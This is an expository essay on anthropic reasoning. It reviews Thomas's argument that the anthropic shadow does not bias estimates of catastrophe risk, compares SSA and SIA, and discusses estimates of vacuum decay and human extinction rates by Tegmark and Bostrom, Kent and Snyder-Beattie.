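Leslie suspected, and Ćirković and colleagues maintained, that people learn little from a record free of catastrophes if they could not have survived to observe a worse one. Thomas thinks this is a mistake, arguing that the anthropic shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk and that people can estimate the frequency of very deadly disasters from the historical record just as they would for harmless events.

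In Thomas's view, the anthropic shadow comes from counting only part of the evidence. Survivors tend to have had unusually quiet histories, so if we take our survival for granted, we should estimate a higher rate of disasters than the one we observe. But our survival is also evidence that deadly disasters are rare. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel, so the observed rate is the best estimate.

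### Jack and the supervolcano

Thomas imagines a planet with one inhabitant in each generation. Before each generation there is a fixed chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and each eruption has a known chance of ending all life. Jack, who lives many generations later, counts the eruptions recorded in the rocks. None of them can have ended all life, because he exists. Thomas says that if the record is long enough, Jack should be confident that the chance of an eruption is close to the frequency he finds.

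A small example shows how the cancellation works. Suppose life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, as in the 2010 paper, and 11 generations have passed. The chance of an eruption before each generation is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, and there are a million planets of each kind:

| | Planets where the chance is 1 in 2 | Planets where the chance is 1 in 11 | Odds in favour of 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
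| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Life survives all 11 generations | about 1,400 | about 391,000 | about 280 to 1 |
| Life survives and the record shows exactly one eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 | about 72 to 1 |

Survival alone favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1. Finding one eruption then reduces the odds to 72 to 1, because about 39% of the surviving dangerous planets have exactly one eruption in their past, compared with about 10% of the surviving safer ones. Someone who tossed a coin 11 times and got one head would reach exactly the same odds in favour of a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance.

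The deadliness of the eruptions makes no difference because a single eruption has a 10% chance of sparing life on either kind of planet. Thomas compares this to a man who tosses a coin repeatedly while his dog watches. The dog sometimes barks at heads, but this time it stays quiet. Its silence is evidence that there were few heads, but once the man has counted them, the silence is no further evidence about the coin.

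### What the figure of 5.5 means

The 5.5 in the 2010 paper is the ratio of a known chance (1 in 2) to the frequency that survivors should expect to find (1 in 11). Geologists instead know roughly how often eruptions happened and want to find the chance. If they found eruptions in 1 of 11 generations and multiplied by 5.5, they would conclude that the chance was 1 in 2. But only about 1 in 73 of the planets in the table with that record has a chance that high.

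Thomas calls this base-rate neglect, the same mistake as interpreting a medical test result without considering how common the disease is. He admits he finds it hard to tell exactly what Ćirković and colleagues meant by their 5.5, so he may be correcting an interpretation they would not accept. But their wording suggests that interpretation, and people who start from a historical frequency should not multiply it by 5.5.

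Thomas applies the same reasoning to disasters that nobody could survive. If every eruption is fatal, Jack will find none in his past, and Thomas thinks Jack should be confident that the chance of an eruption is close to zero. It is probably a little above zero, but so is the chance of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. If Thomas is right, Leslie's objection to Hut and Rees fails, and surviving 100,000 violent cosmic-ray collisions is strong evidence that such collisions are safe.

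### The model with many disasters

Ćirković and colleagues also sketched a model with several possible disasters, and the mathematics supports Thomas. In this model there are N occasions on which a disaster could happen. Each time, the chance of a disaster is α, and the chance that a disaster kills everyone is β. The probability that observers exist and find k disasters in their past is:

[N! ÷ (k! (N − k)!)] × α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

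Ćirković and colleagues treated all values of α and β between 0 and 1 as equally probable beforehand. By Bayes's rule, the probability of each pair of values, given the record, is then proportional to:

α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

Survival changes only the part with β, so the part with α is the same as it would be if the disasters had been harmless. The average estimate of α is (k + 1) ÷ (N + 2). With two disasters on four occasions, that is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, which is also the observed frequency. The average estimate of β falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because people survived both disasters.

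The two effects that Thomas describes both appear here. If observers know only that they have survived four occasions, their average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to about 0.36. When they discover that two disasters happened, it goes back up to 0.5. (The average does not always match the observed frequency. With no disasters on four occasions it is 1/6, but it would also be 1/6 for harmless events, because a short record leaves the prior with a lot of influence.)

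The paper's equation 9, which gives the final probabilities, appears to contain a slip. It divides by (1 + k)(1 + N), which is 15 in this example, but it should multiply by that number for the probabilities to add up to 1. The slip changes the scale of the result but not its shape, so the averages are unaffected.

A sceptic could insist on dividing each likelihood by the probability that any observers survive, which is (1 − αβ)^4 in this example. This would raise the average estimate of α from 0.5 to 0.6. Ćirković and colleagues did not do this in their many-disaster model, although the sceptic's view of survival requires it.

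### A Martian with the same evidence

Thomas then introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies Earth's rocks and finds the same eruptions as Jack. Like the astronomer with the telescope, she would have lived to record a fatal eruption on Earth, so Thomas argues that she should take the frequency of eruptions at face value.

Suppose Jack and Jill now share everything they know. They agree about the history of both planets, and both know that Jack and Jill exist. They differ only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". However common eruptions are, the shared evidence leaves exactly two people that each of them could be, so learning which one they are should not change their estimate of the eruption rate. Anyone who believes in the shadow has to say that Jack and Jill should still disagree about volcanoes after pooling all their data.

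Thomas also has an answer to Bostrom's fishing net, which can't catch fish shorter than six inches. Suppose someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The size of the holes would then be good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could not have caught any. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are little evidence about the diet. If the researcher had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be impressive. In both cases, the evidence depends on how the sample came about. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that such selection problems can arise with any set of things, and that observers have no special place in them.

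But Jill's evidence is as strong as it looks only if she would have studied Earth whether or not anyone lived there. If she had instead searched a million planets for one with inhabitants and then studied its past, she would be like the researcher who sought out centenarians.

### The Cold War

Stuart Armstrong argues more briefly for the same conclusion in *Anthropics made easy?*. He asks whether our survival of the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. Five of the seven people he asked at or around a conference got the answer wrong, and he had only recently changed his own mind.

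Armstrong argues that survival is more probable if the Cold War was safe, since that is what "safe" means. By Bayes's rule, survival must then make it more probable that the Cold War was safe. He thinks people go wrong by focusing on a different statement, that anyone discussing the question must have survived, however dangerous the Cold War was. That statement is true, but it gives the probability of survival for people having the discussion, not the probability that the Cold War was safe given that we survived. Armstrong later marked the rest of the post, a general theory of such problems, as obsolete, but left this argument in place.

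Survival may still be weak evidence of low risk. Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines someone who juggles chainsaws while climbing without a rope and says after a few months that the hobby is perfectly safe. A friend might reply, "If you'd died, you wouldn't be here." Dynomight thinks the friend really means that the hobby is obviously dangerous and that a few months of luck can't outweigh that. Dynomight likewise thinks 62 years without a nuclear war should lower our estimate of the yearly risk, but only modestly.

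### Many planets with the same risk

Someone who believes in the shadow has a better reply if there are many planets. The table of supervolcano planets included both dangerous and safer planets, so a random survivor would probably live on a safer one. Suppose instead that all million planets in the 100-period example have the same unknown risk, either 1% or 0.1% per period.

SSA then gives the sceptic's answer. Every actual observer sees a clean record whether the risk is high or low, so even odds between the two stay even. SIA gives the same answer as the astronomer at the telescope, favouring the lower risk by 2.5 to 1, because about 2.5 times as many planets would be inhabited if the risk were lower.

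However, SSA gives the sceptic's answer only if everyone in the reference class is a survivor. If there were also a million inhabited planets that had never faced the risk, and the reference class included their people, SSA would favour the lower risk by about 1.8 to 1. As the number of these safe planets grew, the odds would approach 2.5 to 1.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies both rules to the Cold War. In its example, humanity had either a 99% or a 10% chance of extinction, with even odds between them, and equal numbers of people live before and after the war. Readers discussed versions with many planets below the post. The odds in favour of the lower risk, for someone living after the war, are:

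| Planets and reference class | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 100 planets with the same risk, counting everyone | about 48 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 100 planets with the same risk, counting only people after the war | 1 to 1 | 90 to 1 |

Leaving out people who lived before the Cold War seems arbitrary, since many of them also lived through it. But for disasters that could have prevented humans from evolving, there are no earlier humans to leave out. The selection effect is hardest to dismiss for vacuum decay, the example Leslie chose, because the laws of physics would presumably make empty space equally unstable everywhere, so no planet would be safe.

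### Why Thomas relies on neither rule

Both rules have strange consequences. If one possible universe has a trillion times as many inhabitants as another, SIA favours it by a trillion to one before any astronomical observations are made. SSA can change the odds someone should assign even to a fair coin toss. Suppose a coin will decide whether the world ever holds 10 people or 100, and Jacob is one of the first 10. If he reasons as if picked at random from everyone who will ever live, he is ten times as likely to be Jacob in the small world as in the large one. He should then be about 91% confident, before the toss, that the coin will give 10 people.

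Thomas thinks Jacob should say 50%. He argues that people should match their confidence to the known chances in ordinary situations, and that it would be unfortunate if they first had to work out how a coin toss might affect the world's population. SIA can also give 50%, because the extra weight it gives to larger populations cancels the shift towards the small world. But Thomas does not want the probability people assign to a coin toss to depend on whether SIA is true. He starts from the ordinary case and will accept whatever follows for an imaginary person who doesn't know who, where or when they are.

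He expects this to be controversial. A convinced supporter of SSA can reply that he has assumed what is in dispute, but must then defend the 91%. Leslie could not easily have adopted Thomas's answer, because it also undermines the doomsday argument. If humanity has a known chance of dying out this century, our place in the order of births gives us no reason to raise that chance.

### Two attempts to correct for the bias

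Tegmark and Bostrom accepted that the selection effect was real and tried to work around it by using the date when the Earth formed. Vacuum decay would destroy existing planets and stop new ones from forming in the same region. If it happened often, few regions would last long enough to produce a late planet with observers, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that an observer would have less than a 5% chance of living on a planet that formed this late if sterilising events happened more than once every 2.5 billion years on average. At one event every 1.1 billion years, the chance would be 0.1%, which is the basis for their limit of about one event per billion years.

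Adrian Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that this method doesn't work for most disasters. An asteroid, for example, can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet. If planets face a constant risk only after they form, early and late planets are equally likely to last long enough for observers to evolve, so we can't infer the risk from the Earth's age. The method does work for vacuum decay, the main disaster Tegmark and Bostrom needed it for. Kent also disputed their claim that the yearly risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion. He noted that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the safety report they relied on shows only that accelerators carry less than a tenth of the natural risk, not less than a thousandth.

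Thomas thinks Tegmark and Bostrom ignored good evidence. They took the existence of observers for granted and used only the Earth's late formation as evidence, but he thinks the existence of observers here shows that this region has escaped vacuum decay for 13.7 billion years. If decay happened more than once every 4.5 billion years on average, the chance of lasting that long would be under 5%. His simpler method therefore gives a limit of 4.5 billion years, nearly twice as strict as their 2.5 billion. Someone who rejects his reasoning can still use their weaker limit, so the dispute changes the estimated risk of vacuum decay by less than a factor of two.

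Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived to estimate upper limits on the yearly extinction risk. They asked how these limits would change if our ancestors had needed a long time to become capable of studying their own past. In one model, this ability arrives by chance and is equally likely to arrive in any year. Even if it usually takes billions of years, their less cautious limit rises only from about 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

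The change is small because if observers appear in a dangerous world, they appear early. Suppose a species typically dies out after 1,000 years but needs a million years on average to develop science. The few species that succeed will typically do so within about 1,000 years, and will therefore have a short past. Humanity's past is much longer, so it is evidence against such a high risk even after the correction.

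The correction can still eliminate the evidence if observers need a fixed time of about 200,000 years to appear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because human development has varied so much. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

According to Thomas, no correction is needed even in that extreme case. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it for granted that humans would become observers at some point, but this is more probable if the extinction rate is low, so it is part of the evidence. The full evidence is that humans have survived for t years and have become observers by now. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the probability of this is:

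F(t) × e^(−μt)

F(t) is the probability that humans would have become observers by now, given that they had survived. It does not depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels when we compare two rates. That leaves e^(−μt), the formula that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used before making any correction. This reply depends on the same premise as the story of Jack and Jill, and someone who uses SSA with many planets can still reject it.

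Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked their limits against other species, which could have gone extinct without preventing our existence. Fossil estimates of the extinction rate for mammals go up to about 1.8 per million species-years, or roughly 1 in 560,000 per year for a typical species. The median human-like species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record. The estimates for mammals and for human-like species are both well within the limits derived from our own survival.
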